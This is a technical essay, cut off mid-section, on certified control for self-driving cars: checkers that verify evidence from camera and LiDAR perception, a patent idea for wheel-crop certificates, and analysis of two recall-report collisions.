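# Checkable image evidence for camera-based vehicle detection in safety assurance

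## Why a learned camera detector needs evidence that can be checked

Camera-based vehicle detection finds cars, lorries and other vehicles in camera images, usually from a camera on a vehicle that drives itself or assists its driver. The detector, the software that does this, is now a neural network. Engineers adjust millions of numerical weights until the network's output matches the labels people have given to a large collection of images, rather than writing rules for what a car looks like. The resulting detector can work very well on average, but nobody can confirm by reading the weights that it will find the next car. This is a problem for safety assurance, the branch of engineering that aims to show that a system will not hurt people in the conditions where it operates.

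Checkable image evidence is one proposed way around the difficulty. Each time the detection software reported a car ahead and its distance, it would have to send supporting evidence, such as a cut-out from the image showing a wheel. A much simpler program would test that evidence before the vehicle acted. A group at MIT and the Toyota Research Institute proposed the idea and built working versions of the general scheme for laser sensors and for lane markings, but the version for vehicles in camera images is described only in one sentence of a patent application.

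### What a detector outputs

For each vehicle it finds, a typical detector outputs a box, a label and a score. The box is four numbers that define a rectangle in the image. The label comes from a fixed list ("car", "bus", "bicycle"). The score is a number between 0 and 1. Later software usually discards boxes whose score is below a threshold and treats the rest as real objects.

A detection's score can't simply be read as the probability that it is right, because the score comes out of the same network as the box, and a fault in the weights that produces a false detection can also give it a high score. Developers can calibrate scores so that about 99 in 100 detections scoring 0.99 are correct, but this is an average over a test set and no longer holds when road conditions differ from those in the test set. Even where it holds, a camera taking ten images a second with one car in view yields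 36,000 detections an hour, and if they all score 0.99, about 360 will be wrong. Errors tend to come in runs, so these are not 360 separate dangers. If the detector misses a car altogether, there is no box and therefore no low score to warn anyone.

Missed and misidentified objects cause many of the failures in automated driving. Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, cite an analysis of nearly 160,000 disengagements, in which an automated driving system gives up control or a human takes it back. Perception errors, most of them in object detection, directly caused 21%. They attribute another 53% to indirect effects of perception on planning and control, which seems high, since a planner can fail even with correct input. They also attribute the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across the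 road, partly to the system's failure to identify her robustly.

Showing by test driving alone that autonomous cars have a lower fatality rate than human drivers would take hundreds of millions of miles. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) takes the human rate as one death in 100 million miles and cites a RAND Corporation figure that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. To reconstruct the figure, suppose deaths occur at random at a rate of $r$ per mile, so that the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-rn}$. A record with no deaths rules out the human rate with 95% confidence once that chance falls to 5%, which happens when $rn$ is about 3. With $r$ at one in 100 million, $n$ is about 300 million miles; 275 million corresponds to a slightly higher human rate, about 1.09 per 100 million.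 A single death along the way would raise the required mileage.

Fleets add miles every year, so distance is becoming less of an obstacle. A more lasting obstacle, which Jackson and colleagues also raise, is that a safety record applies only to the software version that produced it, so any change to the code invalidates the statistics. Every retraining of a neural detector is such a change.

### Arguing from the design

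Most engineering proceeds without statistics of this kind. Structural engineers, for example, argue from the design that a new skyscraper will stand. A safety case similarly argues, step by step and with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. For a car, the steps include what the software must do, how the sensors and brakes behave physically, and what the people nearby will do. Mathematical proof can support some steps, while others need expert inspection. Jackson and colleagues concede that this approach lacks the scientific footing of statistical testing, because confidence depends on how good the argument is and how far it convinces experts.

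Software is often the weakest part of a system, and formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification) takes a great deal of work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has about 200,000 lines, written by hand over some 25 to 30 person-years. A neural detector is even harder to verify than a large conventional program, because there is no specification to prove anything against. Developers train a network because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels make a car.

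The sensible approach is therefore to shrink the part of the system that needs proof. A system's trusted base is the set of components that must work correctly for the safety claim to hold. In encrypted messaging, for example, the software at the two ends must encrypt and decrypt correctly, but the machines that relay the message can be faulty or hostile, because without the keys they can neither read it nor alter it undetected. A designer who places a component outside the trusted base must show that its failures cannot disable the components inside.

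In a machine that moves, the usual way to get a small trusted base is a runtime monitor, a separate, simpler program that can overrule the main controller. The main controller is the complex, unverified software that interprets the scene and proposes an action. In a self-driving car, it includes the detector. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its sophisticated flight controller runs alongside a second one, built on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design. The Simplex architecture generalises this idea. Its designer works out the states from which a conservative backup controller can still recover, and the backup takes over when the system reaches the edge of that set.

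Both arrangements are based on the assumption that control is the hard part. In a car, control is comparatively easy (stopping distance can be calculated with school physics), and the harder problem is establishing what is on the road. A Simplex-style monitor gets its description of the road from the car's ordinary perception software, so the detector remains in the trusted base, where it should not be.

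### Three demands that pull apart

Jackson and colleagues write that they were at first attracted to the obvious fix of giving the monitor some simple perception of its own, but dropped the idea after setting out what a monitor has to achieve.

It should be verifiable, meaning small and simple enough for formal verification or exhaustive testing. It should be tolerant, meaning it intervenes only when the proposed action is dangerous; emergency braking on an empty motorway, for example, is unacceptable. It should also be sensitive, meaning it keeps the car safe across a wide range of typical conditions and prevents avoidable collisions rather than only softening them. *Certified Control*, an earlier version of the paper by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, uses the names verifiable, honest and sound for the same three properties.

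To be both sensitive and tolerant, a monitor has to tell real obstacles from harmless ones, and that takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. A monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive and one that never intervenes is tolerant, but these are useless even though they are easy to verify. In falling snow, for example, a monitor that counts every nearby laser reflection as an obstacle makes the car brake for snowflakes. If it instead ignores a fixed share of nearby reflections, it will also ignore a motorcycle whose outline covers less than that share. A proper snow filter would solve the problem, but it would bring back the complexity that prevents verification.

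Existing products have the same trade-off. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar to judge when the car in front is too close, is not sensitive enough because it may brake too late to avoid a crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe driving, can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only because it relies on the car's full perception system, which makes verification infeasible.

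This is an argument from cases, and its conclusion is only that the three properties seem incompatible in a conventional monitor. A clever small algorithm might avoid the problem for a particular sensor. The problem is hard to avoid for cameras, because a monitor that interpreted images itself would generally need a neural network, leaving the designer with two unverified networks to explain.

### Certified control, step by step

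The MIT and Toyota group proposed making the separate program a checker that doesn't interpret anything itself. Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues call this architecture certified control in *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars*, a short paper for a New York workshop in July 2019. The main controller must send the checker (the group's papers say "interlock" or "monitor") a certificate, which is a message containing the proposed action, selected sensor data and the claimed interpretation of those data.

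In the workshop paper's highway example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and can slow at 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance, $v^2/2a$, is 10 metres, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. Another car is 100 metres ahead. The main controller proposes to speed up to 20 metres per second, which would raise the stopping distance to 40 metres.

1. Each sensor adds a timestamp and a cryptographic signature to its readings. The main controller can choose among signed readings but cannot alter them or make them up.
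2. The main controller analyses the scene by whatever methods its designers like, neural networks included. It then assembles the certificate: the signed current speed, a few signed LiDAR points from the outline of the car ahead (LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses), the claimed distance to that car, and the proposal to accelerate.
3. The checker confirms that the signatures are valid and the timestamps current. It confirms that the claimed distance is no greater than the distances in the readings, and that the car could still stop in time from the new speed even if the one ahead halted instantly.
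4. If every test succeeds, the checker passes the action to a low-level controller, which turns it into commands for brakes, throttle and steering. If any test fails, the checker replaces the action with braking.

The cycle then repeats. While designing the car, engineers write the general argument that if readings of a certain kind pass certain tests, a given action is safe. On the road, each certificate fills in the specifics. The trusted base now consists of the checker, sensors, low-level controller and actuators. It excludes the detector, the planner and the software that merges data from different sensors.

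The checker can still make two sorts of error. A false acceptance, in which it passes a certificate whose claim is wrong, reduces sensitivity. A false rejection, in which it refuses a certificate although the proposed action is safe, reduces tolerance. Jackson and colleagues maintain that certified control can achieve all three properties at once, but this needs a qualification that they partly supply themselves. A bug in the main controller can spoil a certificate on a clear road and make the car brake unnecessarily. Tolerance therefore still depends on the unverified software working correctly, although the architecture makes its failures more likely to cause needless braking than unsafe action.

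The workshop paper treats failed checks strictly because they generally mean the main controller is broken, but it notes that braking may be dangerous when a truck is approaching fast from behind. It suggests giving the checker direct access to sensors solely to test whether its own intervention is safe.

The scheme also needs a main controller that produces intermediate statements that evidence can support, such as "car, 100 metres ahead". Some experimental systems produce no such statements because they use a single network that turns images directly into steering commands.

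### Why checking can be cheaper than finding

A certificate is useful only if checking it takes much less machinery than producing it. Many problems have this property. For example, splitting a 600-digit number into its two large prime factors is infeasible, but multiplying two proposed factors to check that they give the right number takes a moment.

The closest precedent in software is proof-carrying code, which George Necula presented in 1997. Showing that a stranger's program is harmless may take ingenuity, so the supplier does this work and ships the program with a formal proof that it obeys the recipient's safety rules. The recipient's computer runs a small proof checker and refuses the program if the proof does not hold for that program. The recipient does not need to trust the supplier or the tools that produced the proof. The 2019 workshop paper cites this work as a precursor, along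 with program checking, which applies the same division of labour to the results of a computation, and credible compilation, which applies it to the output of a compiler.

The analogy has an important limit. A proof of the kind Necula described covers every run of the program, but evidence about a scene only makes an interpretation credible, and a credible interpretation can still be wrong. Guajardo and colleagues acknowledge that perception allows no guarantee across all possible cases, and they claim only that their certificates give reasonable confidence in the interpretation.

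Checking an answer can also be as hard as finding it. Jackson and colleagues mention deciding whether two graphs (sets of points joined by lines) have the same structure. If they do, anyone can verify it from a correct matching of their points. Showing that they don't seems to require going through every possible matching, though probabilistic checks can help. Claims about vehicles are similar, since an image cut-out of a wheel is evidence that a car is present, but no single cut-out can show that a road is empty.

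For a LiDAR certificate, the 2021 paper reports 32 lines of code in the checker and 2,162 in the part of the main controller that builds the certificate, a ratio of almost 70. Two general-purpose libraries account for 2,064 of the 2,162 lines, but counting them is fair because a monitor that did its own filtering would bring them into the trusted base. For a lane-line certificate based on camera images, the counts are 325 and 1,072 lines, a ratio of about three. The larger program was a naive lane finder with no machine learning, so the ratio would be far larger for a production network. Still, this is the only line count available for camera evidence, and lane lines are much simpler than cars.

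### The trouble with pixels

The highway example depends on LiDAR, which provides unusually good evidence. A returning pulse of light shows that it hit something and that the path was clear up to that point. A handful of LiDAR points can therefore support the claim that the car ahead is 100 metres away, however complex the algorithm that detected it.

According to the workshop paper, no such selection exists for cameras, since there is "no subset of the pixels that would convincingly corroborate the inferred situation". The paper leaves the reason mostly unstated. Jackson and colleagues later gave a physical explanation: a single pixel, unlike a LiDAR point, carries no information about the car's surroundings without further context. The same contrast appears on the project's web page, MIT CSAIL's *An Interlock for Self Driving Cars*.

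In a simple camera model, an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, a car 1.8 metres wide at 100 metres spans 18 pixels, and so does a 0.9-metre-wide picture of a car on the back of a van at 50 metres. Each pixel gives a direction but not a distance. The pixels must also be interpreted to determine what they depict, which is the detector's job.

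The 2019 paper concluded that camera perception would need additional mechanisms to supply evidence under certified control, not that cameras are unusable. The same group soon found one for lane markings, a certificate that contains the camera image and the claimed lines. It works in part because road standards fix the distance between lane lines, which gives the checker a known shape to test against. The 2021 paper still rates that certificate as inherently less trustworthy than the LiDAR one. Although cars in general have no comparable standard layout, a particular make of car does.

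### What the patent application adds

That seems to be the thought behind the proposal for vehicles. *Certified Control for Self-Driving Cars* (Jackson, DeCastro and colleagues, 2021), a US patent application filed in November 2019, repeats the objection to pixels almost word for word in paragraph 69. It adds an example, absent from the workshop paper, in which the main controller could state the model and pose of the car ahead and support this with small pieces of the camera image that show distinctive features, such as wheels. Pose here means the vehicle's position and orientation relative to the camera. A crop is a small region cut from the image for this purpose, and a part is an identifiable piece of the vehicle, such as a wheel, a lamp or a number plate.

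The application does not explain why the model and pose should accompany the crops, but the formula above suggests a reason. Once $W$ is known, distance follows from the image as $Z = fW/w$. More generally, the dimensions of a known model in a claimed pose can be used to predict where each wheel should appear in the image, and a crop from that spot can be checked for a wheel. A wrong distance claim would put the predicted wheels in the wrong places. This explanation is a reconstruction, as the application's paragraph contains no geometry.

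The paragraph leaves out nearly everything else an engineer would need. It lists no parts other than wheels, and it gives no number or size for the crops and no format for the pose. It does not explain how the checker would recognise a wheel without a neural network of its own, which may be the hardest question in the scheme. Nor does it specify how far a part could be from its predicted position before the checker rejected the certificate. It reports no experiment. It also leaves unclear whether the crops are meant to establish that a car is there, that it is at the stated distance, or that nothing is nearer. The application's worked example of a car ahead uses LiDAR points.

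The United States granted the patent, No. 11,745,732, on 5 September 2023. The twenty claims of the granted version, *Certified control for self-driving cars* (2023), protect an architecture in which a main controller presents an action with a certificate, and an interlock uses sensor data from the certificate to confirm that the action is safe. No claim mentions a camera, an image crop or a vehicle part. The grant means that examiners accepted the claims as new and inventive, not that a well-designed checker would accept wheels in image crops as evidence of a vehicle.

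### Whether anyone has built it

The group's later work went in other directions. The project's MIT CSAIL page, last updated in April 2022, lists two kinds of certificate it had explored, one for lane lines and one for LiDAR data in snow, and gives LiDAR as its focus at the time. Wang's MIT thesis, *Testing certified control for LIDAR and vision perception via physical testing*, covers trials of the project's LiDAR and vision certificates on hardware and in simulation.

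The certificate most similar to one for vehicle detection is by Guajardo and colleagues, who tested it in the CARLA driving simulator in scenarios that included following another car and approaching a stationary one. Their main controller uses camera and LiDAR data together to divide the scene into objects with labels such as "car" and "pedestrian". However, the certificate contains only LiDAR points, which they chose because such points have a direct physical meaning. The implementation so far uses the labels only to separate the road surface from everything else. If a detector labelled a lorry as a pedestrian, the checker would still accept the certificate, provided that the points were coherent and far enough away.

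The related-work section of the 2021 paper also mentions image regions. It cites research that finds which regions of an image most influenced a network's output, and suggests that a perception system might present such regions to the checker as evidence. These regions would show an engineer what the output depended on, but a network can depend on the wrong thing. The wheel proposal instead provides evidence about the road, in the form of a crop of a wheel at a predicted position.

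We found no published implementation of the wheel-and-pose certificate. This is weak evidence that none exists, since a manufacturer could have tried the idea without publishing the results.

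## Deciding which claim the evidence must support

Driving software that acts on a detector's report of "car, 40 metres ahead" usually relies on several claims: that something is there (existence), that it is a vehicle (class), that its nearest point is at least a distance $Z$ away (distance), that it will move in a certain way over the next few seconds (motion), and that nothing nearer is in the path (clear path). Evidence that supports one of these claims can be worthless for another, so a designer has to choose the claim before choosing the evidence.

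| Claim | What the car may do if it holds | Cost of a wrong claim | What a wheel crop adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Brake or steer away | Needless braking, perhaps a rear-end collision | Direct evidence |
| Class | Apply rules for vehicles, such as queuing behind one, or use stored dimensions | Wrong dimensions and wrong expectations of behaviour | Direct evidence |
| Distance | Choose a speed and a following gap | A collision if the object is nearer than claimed, lost time if it is further away | Evidence only when combined with geometry |
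| Motion | Follow closely, merge or pull out | Braking too late, or steering into the other vehicle's path | Almost nothing |
| Clear path | Keep going or speed up | A collision with whatever the detector missed | Almost nothing |

A missed car makes the main controller's claim that the path is clear false. It does not count here as a wrong existence claim, because the detector has claimed nothing. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four fatal crashes under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the software failed to detect something in the vehicle's path: a truck, a white semi-trailer and a crash attenuator (a cushion that protects the end of a barrier). In the fourth, the software ignored a pedestrian because the pedestrian's classification changed. The clear-path claim was false in all four, though the list is short, and Bansal, Kim and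 colleagues warn that it describes how the software responded, which may not be what caused the crash.

### What avoiding a collision requires

Perception Simplex is a design that runs a simple LiDAR obstacle detector beside the neural one and intervenes when the neural one misses an obstacle. To keep the LiDAR detector simple, Bansal and colleagues worked out which properties of an obstacle a car must detect to avoid hitting it.

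Class is not among them. Let $O_1, \dots, O_M$ be the areas of road that the obstacles occupy, and let $\mathbf{1}_{X \setminus O_i}(x)$ equal 1 if the position $x$ lies outside obstacle $i$ and 0 otherwise. A position is safe if it lies outside every obstacle, and

$$\prod_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}_{X \setminus O_i}(x) = \mathbf{1}_{X \setminus (O_1 \cup \dots \cup O_M)}(x).$$

The right-hand side depends only on the total occupied area, so a planner can avoid collisions without identifying or classifying the individual obstacles. This argument is weaker when obstacles move, because the formula takes their future positions as given, and a car's likely movements differ from a pedestrian's. Bansal and colleagues accept that class helps with prediction but treat this as a matter of performance. For safety, they use the region an obstacle could occupy in the time the planner's own car needs to stop.

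The claim must include distance, but for safety it only needs to rule out overestimates. Underestimating the distance to an obstacle makes the car drive more slowly than it needs to, while overestimating it makes every decision based on that distance unsafe. The evidence should therefore show that the obstacle is "at least $Z$ away". No sensor avoids overestimates entirely, so the design needs a firm limit on them. Suppose a car needs 40 metres to stop, the claimed distance is 43 metres and the error can reach 5 metres. The checker has to use 38 metres and reject the claim as insufficient.

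The one-sided claim also reduces what the software must detect. If it has detected a wall between two carriageways, it need not detect the cars hidden behind the wall, because a vehicle that avoids the wall also avoids those cars.

A designer can do without the motion claim, at a price in road space. Take two cars travelling at 20 metres per second, the second of which brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second. It covers 10 metres during the delay and 40 metres while braking. If the car in front might stop dead, as the workshop paper's highway example assumed, the gap must be 50 metres. If the car in front can brake no harder than the one behind, it also travels 40 metres before stopping, and a gap of 10 metres is enough. In general the gap must be at least

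$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{u^2}{2b},$$

where $v$, $\tau$ and $a$ are the following car's speed, delay and braking rate, and $u$ and $b$ are the speed and hardest braking of the car in front. With $b$ at 8 metres per second squared the answer is 25 metres. The motion claim is worth up to 40 metres of road in this example, and a car that left a 50-metre gap in city traffic would have other drivers cutting into it all day.

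### What a wheel can show

A crop of a wheel is direct evidence about an object's existence and class. Wheels on a road are usually attached to a vehicle, but a spare on a tailgate or a tyre lying on the verge could look much the same in a small crop, and trailers have wheels too.

For distance, the checker also needs the vehicle's dimensions and pose, and even then the result is the distance to the wheel. Bansal and colleagues define the relevant distance as the shortest one between the outlines of the two vehicles. An ordinary car's rear axle is most of a metre in front of its rear bumper, so a checker that used the wheel's distance as the car's would make the dangerous error of overestimating it. The error would be larger if a ladder stuck out of the back. Bansal and colleagues also require the line on the road that the obstacle makes unsafe to cross. One wheel gives a single point on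 that line, while two wheels on the same axle mark most of it.

A single image contains very little evidence of motion. A turned front wheel can suggest a vehicle's direction but not its speed. Two crops taken a known time apart could show how far the vehicle had moved, but any claim about its next move would still be a prediction.

A wheel crop falls furthest short of supporting the clear-path claim. A recognised wheel at a known distance shows that nothing opaque stands between it and the camera, but only along the lines of sight that end on the wheel. From directly behind, a car's two rear tyres present perhaps 0.25 square metres, and the bumper hides part of that. A lane 3.6 metres wide has a cross-section of 5.4 square metres up to a height of 1.5 metres. Crops of both tyres would support the claim for less than 5% of that area, and a motorcycle could be in the rest.

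### How LiDAR points show a clear path

Jackson and colleagues built a LiDAR certificate that supports the clear-path claim with a complete argument, from lines of code to objects on the road. It does not need to establish that any object exists or what class it belongs to.

The argument starts from the premise that a returning pulse met nothing solid on its way. This premise can fail, and Bansal and colleagues list dust, smoke, fog and rain as causes, along with surfaces that are extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent.

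The main controller selects readings in horizontal rows across the lane. Because these lie at different distances, the checker first scales them onto an imaginary upright plane at the car's stopping distance $d$, by multiplying the sideways and vertical coordinates of a reading at forward distance $z$ by $d/z$. It then makes three checks:

- *Distance.* Every reading lies at or beyond the stopping distance.
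- *Spread.* The readings in each row reach from one edge of the lane to the other, and the rows reach from the bottom of the lane's cross-section to the top.
- *Density.* Neighbouring readings in a row are at most $\delta$ apart, neighbouring rows are at most $h$ apart, and no reading strays more than $e$ from the stated height of its row.

Inferring from these checks that the road is empty depends on what the paper calls the line segment lemma. Let points $x_0, \dots, x_{n-1}$ lie on a line between the lane edges $L$ and $R$, with $x_0$ within $\delta$ of $L$, $x_{n-1}$ within $\delta$ of $R$, and consecutive points at most $\delta$ apart. Then every segment between $L$ and $R$ that is longer than $\delta$ contains at least one of the points.

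Jackson and colleagues prove this by cases, but a proof by contradiction is just as short. Suppose a segment from $s$ to $t$ is longer than $\delta$ and contains none of the points. The first point is at most $L + \delta$, which is less than $t$, so it lies to the left of $s$. By the same reasoning, the last point lies to the right of $t$. So somewhere in the sequence, a point to the left of $s$ is followed by one to the right of $t$. These two points are more than $\delta$ apart, which violates the density check. Jackson and colleagues also used Z3, an automated theorem prover, to confirm the lemma for every number of points from 3 to 99.

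Suppose an obstacle wider than $\delta$ stood across one of the rows, nearer than the stopping distance. By the lemma, at least one reading in that row would fall within the obstacle's outline. The pulse for that reading would have hit the obstacle and returned a distance below $d$, so the distance check would have failed.

The paper appears to understate its height limit slightly. It states that the checks exclude any obstacle wider than $\delta$ and taller than $h + e$. But the readings in one row may all be $e$ above their stated height while those in the row below are all $e$ below theirs, which leaves a gap of $h + 2e$. With $h$ at 20 centimetres and $e$ at 3, an obstacle 25 centimetres tall would fit through, although the stated limit is 23. The error is easy to fix, but neither a hand proof nor a machine check revealed it, because the machine checked only the one-dimensional lemma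 and not the step from that lemma to the claim about the road.

### An example with numbers

Richmond's MIT thesis, *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which is behind much of this work, gives one possible setting for the horizontal spacing. This setting rules out obstacles 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 miles per hour, and obstacles 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres.

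In one example, a lane is 3.6 metres wide at a stopping distance of 96 metres, and $\delta$ is 0.9 metres. A row with readings at 0.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 2.9 metres from one edge passes the spread and density checks. A car 1.8 metres wide must cover at least one of these positions wherever it stands in the lane, but a motorcycle 0.7 metres wide could stand between 1.35 and 2.05 metres and cover none. Richmond acknowledges that this setting would establish the absence of a car but not of a motorcycle, and that ruling out a motorcycle takes more readings.

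Suppose the main controller fails to recognise a car that spans 0.9 to 2.7 metres across the lane and is too close for the proposed speed. If the controller includes any reading from the car, the distance check fails. If it leaves out both readings that fall on the car, the density check fails because the neighbouring readings, at 0.5 and 2.9 metres, are 2.4 metres apart. If it leaves out a whole side of the lane, the spread check fails. Its only other option is to invent readings, which the sensor's signatures are meant to prevent. Richmond goes through the same options for a mailbox 25 centimetres wide at a distance of 10 metres.

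### The racecar tests

The group tested the scheme on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a LiDAR scanner on top. In one test, they dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow. The main controller filtered out the confetti, and the checker accepted the certificate because the remaining readings were still dense enough. In the other test, they altered the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left too wide a gap in the readings, so the checker rejected the certificate.

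Jackson and colleagues present the confetti test as evidence of sensitivity and the cable test as evidence of tolerance, but these labels seem to be swapped. By the paper's definitions, a tolerant monitor allows safe actions, which the confetti test checks, and a sensitive monitor blocks unsafe actions, which the cable test checks. Richmond's thesis labels the tests correctly.

Richmond describes the tests as two data points on either side of a boundary, and they support little more than that. They show that the checker can accept and can refuse, but not how often it does either wrongly. The car's readings were also unsigned, and the checker assumed top speed throughout because the car could not measure its own speed accurately enough.

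The checker's small size is a firmer result. It has 32 lines against the controller's 2,162, so the group could verify it by hand. An earlier checker, described in Richmond's thesis, had 82 lines and had to sort the readings and work out the height of each row. The group later required the controller to sort the readings and state the heights. The controller can also thin out the evidence before sending it. In one recorded scan, it cut more than 25,000 readings to about 70, and the checker's running time fell from 3.3 to 0.6 milliseconds. Shifting work to the controller should also help with camera evidence, where the controller could state which part each crop shows and where in the image it came from.

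Most of the limits that the group acknowledges concern what the certificate claims. It covers only the size and shape of obstacles, so it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size, and a shower of small stones may be mistaken for snow. It rules out only obstacles that exceed both the minimum width and the minimum height, so it can miss a thin or leaning pole. The scanner's rows are at fixed angles, and a parking barrier can fall between two of them. The checker also evaluates each certificate independently of the previous one. Jackson and colleagues correctly maintain that these limits weaken the safety property without making it less credible, but even a credible guarantee is not enough for a motorway if it misses motorcycles at 96 metres.

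Designers of camera evidence should note what the spread and density checks do. Each reading is evidence about one line of sight, and these two checks require the controller to supply readings all the way across the lane. The wheel proposal has no equivalent, so a controller that sends two genuine wheels does not have to account for the road beside them.

### Certified Perception

At a workshop in May 2021, Guajardo and colleagues presented a design that extends the LiDAR scheme. Its certificate divides the readings into objects and gives each a velocity, so it supports claims about an object's existence, distance and current motion, as well as claims that the path is clear. The design targets three errors: missing an object, merging separate objects (such as a pedestrian and a car) into one, and confusing the road surface with an obstacle.

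The readings present in a certificate must be enough to justify the interpretation. Missing readings can't count as evidence, because a controller can always leave things out. This applies even to the sky, which the certificate has to represent with readings at infinite distance.

The checker applies five tests. For each object the controller supplies a list of pairs of points that links the object together.

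1. *Spatial contiguity.* The two points in each pair are no further apart than a set maximum.
2. *Consistent velocity.* The two points in each pair move at nearly the velocity claimed for the object.
3. *Sufficient density.* The checker divides the space ahead into a grid, and every cell contains at least one point.
4. *Ground height.* Every point labelled as ground is at ground level.
5. *Collision distance.* No point of any object lies within the stopping distance, which the checker works out from both velocities and assumed maximum braking rates.

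For the velocity test, the certificate assumes a three-dimensional velocity for every point. Most LiDAR units on cars don't measure velocity, and those that do measure it only along the beam.

The group's four scenarios in the CARLA simulator were following a car, approaching a stationary car, meeting a bicycle crossing the road (modelled on the Tempe crash), and driving behind vehicles so close together that the controller could not tell them apart. In the bicycle scenario, the controller had divided the scene correctly, but the bicycle was too close for the car's speed. The checker detected this with the collision test and would have ordered emergency braking. The paper is very short, gives no error rates, and describes only the bicycle scenario's result in detail.

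The tests cannot detect when a single object has been split into several. The checker tests whether the points within each claimed object belong together, but not whether two claimed objects are really one. If the controller reports the front and back halves of a lorry as two vehicles, both halves can pass every test. For collision avoidance, this is less serious than wrongly merging two objects, since both halves remain obstacles. It matters more for a certificate that identifies a vehicle's make from its wheels, because the distance between the wheels helps identify the make only if they belong to the same vehicle.

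Guajardo and colleagues also report that the checker can wrongly reject a connected object when the sensor sees its surface almost edge-on, because neighbouring readings can then be far apart in depth. They call this a failure of the density check, though it sounds more like a failure of the contiguity test. The tests also make no allowance for sensor noise or missing points.

### Two collisions

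The list of claims can be tested against real failures described in recall filings. When a manufacturer recalls a product over a safety defect, it files a report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes it. Manufacturers write these reports themselves, so they choose which causes to give.

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix, Arizona, ran into a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving along the shared center turn lane. The pickup trailed at an angle, partly in the next lane, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

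Waymo said that its software may have wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. It did not report that the software had failed to see the pickup, or state what movement the software had expected. In its public account, Waymo (2024) described the pickup as "persistently angled" across the two lanes.

Correct evidence of parts would not have prevented this error. The pickup had real wheels and lamps, and the controller could have sent genuine crops of them with the right model and pose. The checker would have correctly accepted the pickup's existence, class and distance. The pose might even have misled the prediction software, since a pickup that faces the car behind it looks like oncoming traffic. The filing describes the defect as involving a towed vehicle whose rearmost axle is steered to one side. On a pickup towed backwards, that is the front axle. Crops of its wheels could have shown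 why the vehicle was not following in line, but a checker that tests only whether a wheel is in the predicted place would ignore their angle.

The other incident took place in San Francisco on 23 March 2023, when an articulated city bus (two sections joined by a flexible joint) pulled out from a stop in front of a Cruise car. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections at first, but then the rear section hid the front one and the bus slowed down. The software used the expected behaviour of the hidden front section to calculate that the bus was still moving forward, and braked too late. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the car hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, causing minor damage and no injuries.

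Here too, crops of the vehicle's parts, such as its lamps or number plate, would have been genuine, because the back of the bus was in plain view. The class claim was also correct, but it contributed to a wrong claim about motion. The software had identified the bus as one that could bend, and therefore predicted that the rear section would follow the front. Articulated buses are also a problem for the wheel-and-pose scheme itself, because a vehicle that bends does not have a single pose.

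The checker might have prevented both collisions if it had ignored the predictions and required each car to be able to stop short of the nearest visible surface in its path. It would probably have ordered braking earlier, provided that it had the distance right and counted the overhanging pickup as being in the path. The collision test in Certified Perception is similar, since it uses each object's measured velocity rather than a forecast. The splitting error would have done no harm with the bus, because the checker would still have braked for the rear section even if it mistook it for a separate vehicle. However, this rule requires cars to keep a wider following gap.

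These two low-speed collisions were chosen because they suit the question, and they don't show how common prediction errors are. The four fatal crashes that Bansal and colleagues list happened instead because the software did not detect, or did not respond to, what was in front of it. Wheel crops would not have helped there either, because a controller that has not detected a truck sends no picture of its wheels.

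### Which claim to choose

Wheel-and-pose evidence is best suited to supporting a claim about a vehicle's distance. A claim that the vehicle exists, on its own, justifies only braking, which the checker orders anyway when a certificate fails. Avoiding a collision does not require knowing the vehicle's class, although the checker needs the class to look up the vehicle's dimensions. A cautious assumption about the vehicle's motion can replace a claim about it. But overestimating the distance is dangerous, and the positions of identified parts could reveal the error.

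The clear-path claim would then need its own evidence. Certified Perception requires positive evidence for every part of the lane, which for a camera would mean crops of bare road and a checker that can recognise it. LiDAR supplies such evidence more easily, but a LiDAR certificate also sets a lower limit on the distance to anything large enough for it to detect, so on a car with LiDAR, wheel crops would mainly provide a second check on distance. A car with only cameras needs wheel crops more, but it has no comparable way to show that the rest of the lane is empty.

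## Choosing the vehicle parts and image regions to send

To support a distance claim, a certificate needs vehicle parts that would appear in the wrong place or at the wrong size if the distance were wrong. Jackson and colleagues give no criteria for choosing parts, so the six criteria used here follow from what the checker has to do.

The camera must be able to see the part from the relevant angle, which is directly behind when the camera's car is following another. The part should be specific to vehicles, because a crop of something also found on buildings is weak evidence of a car. Its real size should be known so that the checker can calculate distance from the pixels it spans. It should be fixed rigidly in one place on the body so that the checker can compare its position with stored dimensions. It must cover enough pixels, and a simple program must be able to test for it, because a part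 that only a neural network can recognise would bring a neural network back into the trusted base.

### The pixel budget

With a focal length $f$ of 1,200 pixels, a wheel 0.65 metres in diameter spans $w = fW/Z = 1200 \times 0.65 / 40 = 19.5$ pixels at 40 metres and 7.8 pixels at 100 metres. The image can show a dark tyre around a lighter rim at 40 metres, but at 100 metres the tyre's sidewall, about 0.12 metres deep, is only 1.4 pixels thick, and the wheel is little more than a dark blob.

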